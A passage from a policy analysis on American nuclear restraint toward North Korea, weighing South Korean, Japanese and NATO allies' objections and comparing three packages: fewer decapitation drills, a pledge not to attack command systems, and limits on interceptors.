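American restraint could lead South Korea to build a bomb, and that danger is large enough to undo the benefit of restraint. In the earlier worked example, a fully believed American pledge lowers the yearly chance of attack under human control to 0.5%, and the leader keeps people in charge as long as it stays below 0.6%. If a South Korean bomb would add 0.4 percentage points to that chance, the machine could reduce the added danger only by deterring an attack. If M stayed at 0.4%, a leader who saw more than a 25% chance that American restraint would lead to a South Korean bomb would automate despite the pledge.

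Consultation has eased this pressure before. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons if the threat grew. That April, he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT, and Washington agreed to a new group where the two governments discuss nuclear planning. If the United States offers Kim anything, it would be wise to settle the terms in that group first.

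### Japan

Since December 2022, Japan's strategy has included "counterstrike" weapons that can hit missile sites in an attacker's territory. The government describes them as a minimum measure of self-defence and rules out pre-emptive attacks. But it holds that Japan may act once an enemy has begun an attack, which could be before the first missile lands, so Kim is as unsure about when Japan would strike as he is with Kill Chain. The US Senate Armed Services Committee is encouraging Japan by asking, in its defence bill for 2027, for a report on American help in fielding these weapons.

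Japan's government has long been wary of an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It says such promises mean little unless all nuclear states make them together and others can verify them. Japan also relies on American nuclear weapons to deter chemical, biological and large conventional attacks. A promise not to strike Kim's command posts pre-emptively would be narrower, because it would leave the United States free to use nuclear weapons first in other circumstances. Japanese officials would probably want that freedom stated explicitly.

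U.S. allies also worry about being left out of a deal. Japan wants North Korea to give up ballistic missiles of every range, while the American strategy focuses on those that can cross the Pacific. If Trump accepted limits only on long-range missile tests, he could make Americans safer but leave the missiles aimed at Japan in place.

Yet Japan and South Korea would also suffer most from a mistaken North Korean launch. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) cites an estimate that 18 fairly low-yield weapons, used mainly in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within a few weeks. Both governments have their own reasons to want an officer in charge of North Korea's weapons, and Washington could appeal to those reasons when making the case for restraint to them.

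### NATO and its eastern members

NATO has never adopted a no-first-use policy. The Biden administration considered one for the United States and decided in 2022 that it carried "an unacceptable level of risk", because rivals could do strategic damage without nuclear weapons. Several allies had lobbied against it. Colby and Correll have confirmed that the policy on first use will stay as it is under Trump.

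NATO's eastern members mostly fear that Washington will make concessions to Moscow at their expense. In December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia proposed treaties that would have removed other allies' forces from the countries that joined NATO after 1997. NATO refused. Poland has since asked to host American nuclear weapons. If Washington accepted limits that it considered a modest way to calm Russia, Poles or Estonians could see them as a first step toward meeting Russia's 2021 demand.

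An earlier American concession on missile defence shows how this can happen. In September 2009, Barack Obama cancelled plans for ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, and chose a system better suited to Iran's shorter-range missiles. Russian leaders praised the decision. Many Poles were angry, partly because Washington announced it on the 70th anniversary of the Soviet invasion of Poland. The United States eventually built a base in Poland with different interceptors, and Russia objects to it as well.

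Allies now have more reason to be nervous. In February 2026, Colby told NATO ministers that Europe must take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Pentagon calls Russia a "persistent yet manageable" threat to the eastern members, according to OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research centre. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, describes a "quiet retreat from European defense". Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, says allied capitals are urgently debating the nuclear guarantee itself (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

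To reassure NATO allies, the House committee's 2027 defence bill would tell the defence secretary to restate the American commitment to NATO nuclear sharing, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. Restating it would not conflict with a promise not to attack Russian command posts, but Moscow might trust that promise less if the United States moved more nuclear bombs east.

### Three possible packages

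The options could come in three packages, which differ mainly in what they cost and how much the other side could see.

| Package | Cost to the United States and allies | How easily they could reverse it | What the other side could see | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer decapitation drills and less talk of killing leaders | Low: some lost practice | Within months | Drills and speeches, but not plans | Military commanders, South Korean conservatives |
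| A mutual pledge not to attack nuclear command systems | Moderate: fewer ways to disable an enemy's forces | At once and in secret | Little until someone breaks it | Supporters of damage limitation, defenders of KMPR |
| Limits on interceptors or strike forces, in return for steps that others can check | Low to moderate with Russia, high with North Korea | Slowly, if equipment is destroyed or never built | A great deal | Trump on Golden Dome, many in Congress, nervous allies |

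Panda's 2022 proposal that South Korea stop emphasising decapitation is the closest to the package on drills and rhetoric, and Lee has already moved partly in that direction by postponing exercises. Conservatives in Seoul could object that Kim would receive a concession without making one.

These changes are too small to remove much of Kim's fear, but they could reduce the time he spends expecting an attack. Suppose he would have launch orders ready, or an automated launch system switched on, for 40 tense days a year, and that allied drills cause the tension on 20 of them. If each day is equally dangerous, removing those drills would halve the yearly risk of a mistaken launch without changing his system.

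Perkovich and colleagues want nuclear powers to pledge not to attack one another's command systems, and also to give up plans and equipment for pre-emptive attacks on one another's nuclear forces where such plans lead to arms races or faster launches. A pledge limited to command systems should be easier for Washington and Moscow to accept, since each has already warned the other against attacking them. The first Trump administration's nuclear policy, which Colby has called "very good", listed non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear command and warning systems among those that might bring a nuclear response. Russia's doctrine contains a similar warning.

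An agreement that India and Pakistan signed in 1988 is a partial precedent. They promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January, even after years in which they have fought. The agreement covers facilities such as reactors, and neither country has to say where its leaders would go in a war. Kim would never hand over a list of his bunkers, so a pledge with him would have to name types of target instead, such as leadership shelters and the links used for launch orders. American commanders would then have to judge in wartime which sites those were.

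The pledge could lapse once Kim used a nuclear weapon, which would preserve KMPR as a threat of retaliation. Supporters of damage limitation would still object, because disabling an enemy's command system might stop missiles that a first strike had missed. Kim could observe very little, so he would probably not believe the pledge unless the allies also changed their exercises.

Perkovich and colleagues also support something close to the third package. They recommend limiting homeland defences enough to prevent arms races, and writing down restraints in a form that lets each side confirm compliance. Trump says China suggested a similar bargain, in which the United States would give up 2,000 weapons and China would end its build-up, but he did not mention inspections.

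Perkovich and colleagues admit there is little political hope for much of this today, but point out that prospects looked just as poor in the early 1980s, and that Nixon and Reagan both signed major arms agreements despite their reputations as hawks. Missile defence could still prevent a bargain. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept limits on his missile defence programme. Trump is at least as attached to Golden Dome, and its goals are now written into law.

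A bargain with Russia might have a better chance if it covered only interceptors in orbit or in the United States and excluded the base in Poland, because Poland would then lose no defenses on its own territory. South Korea and Japan would object far more strongly to the same bargain with North Korea, because it would make American promises to defend them harder to believe.
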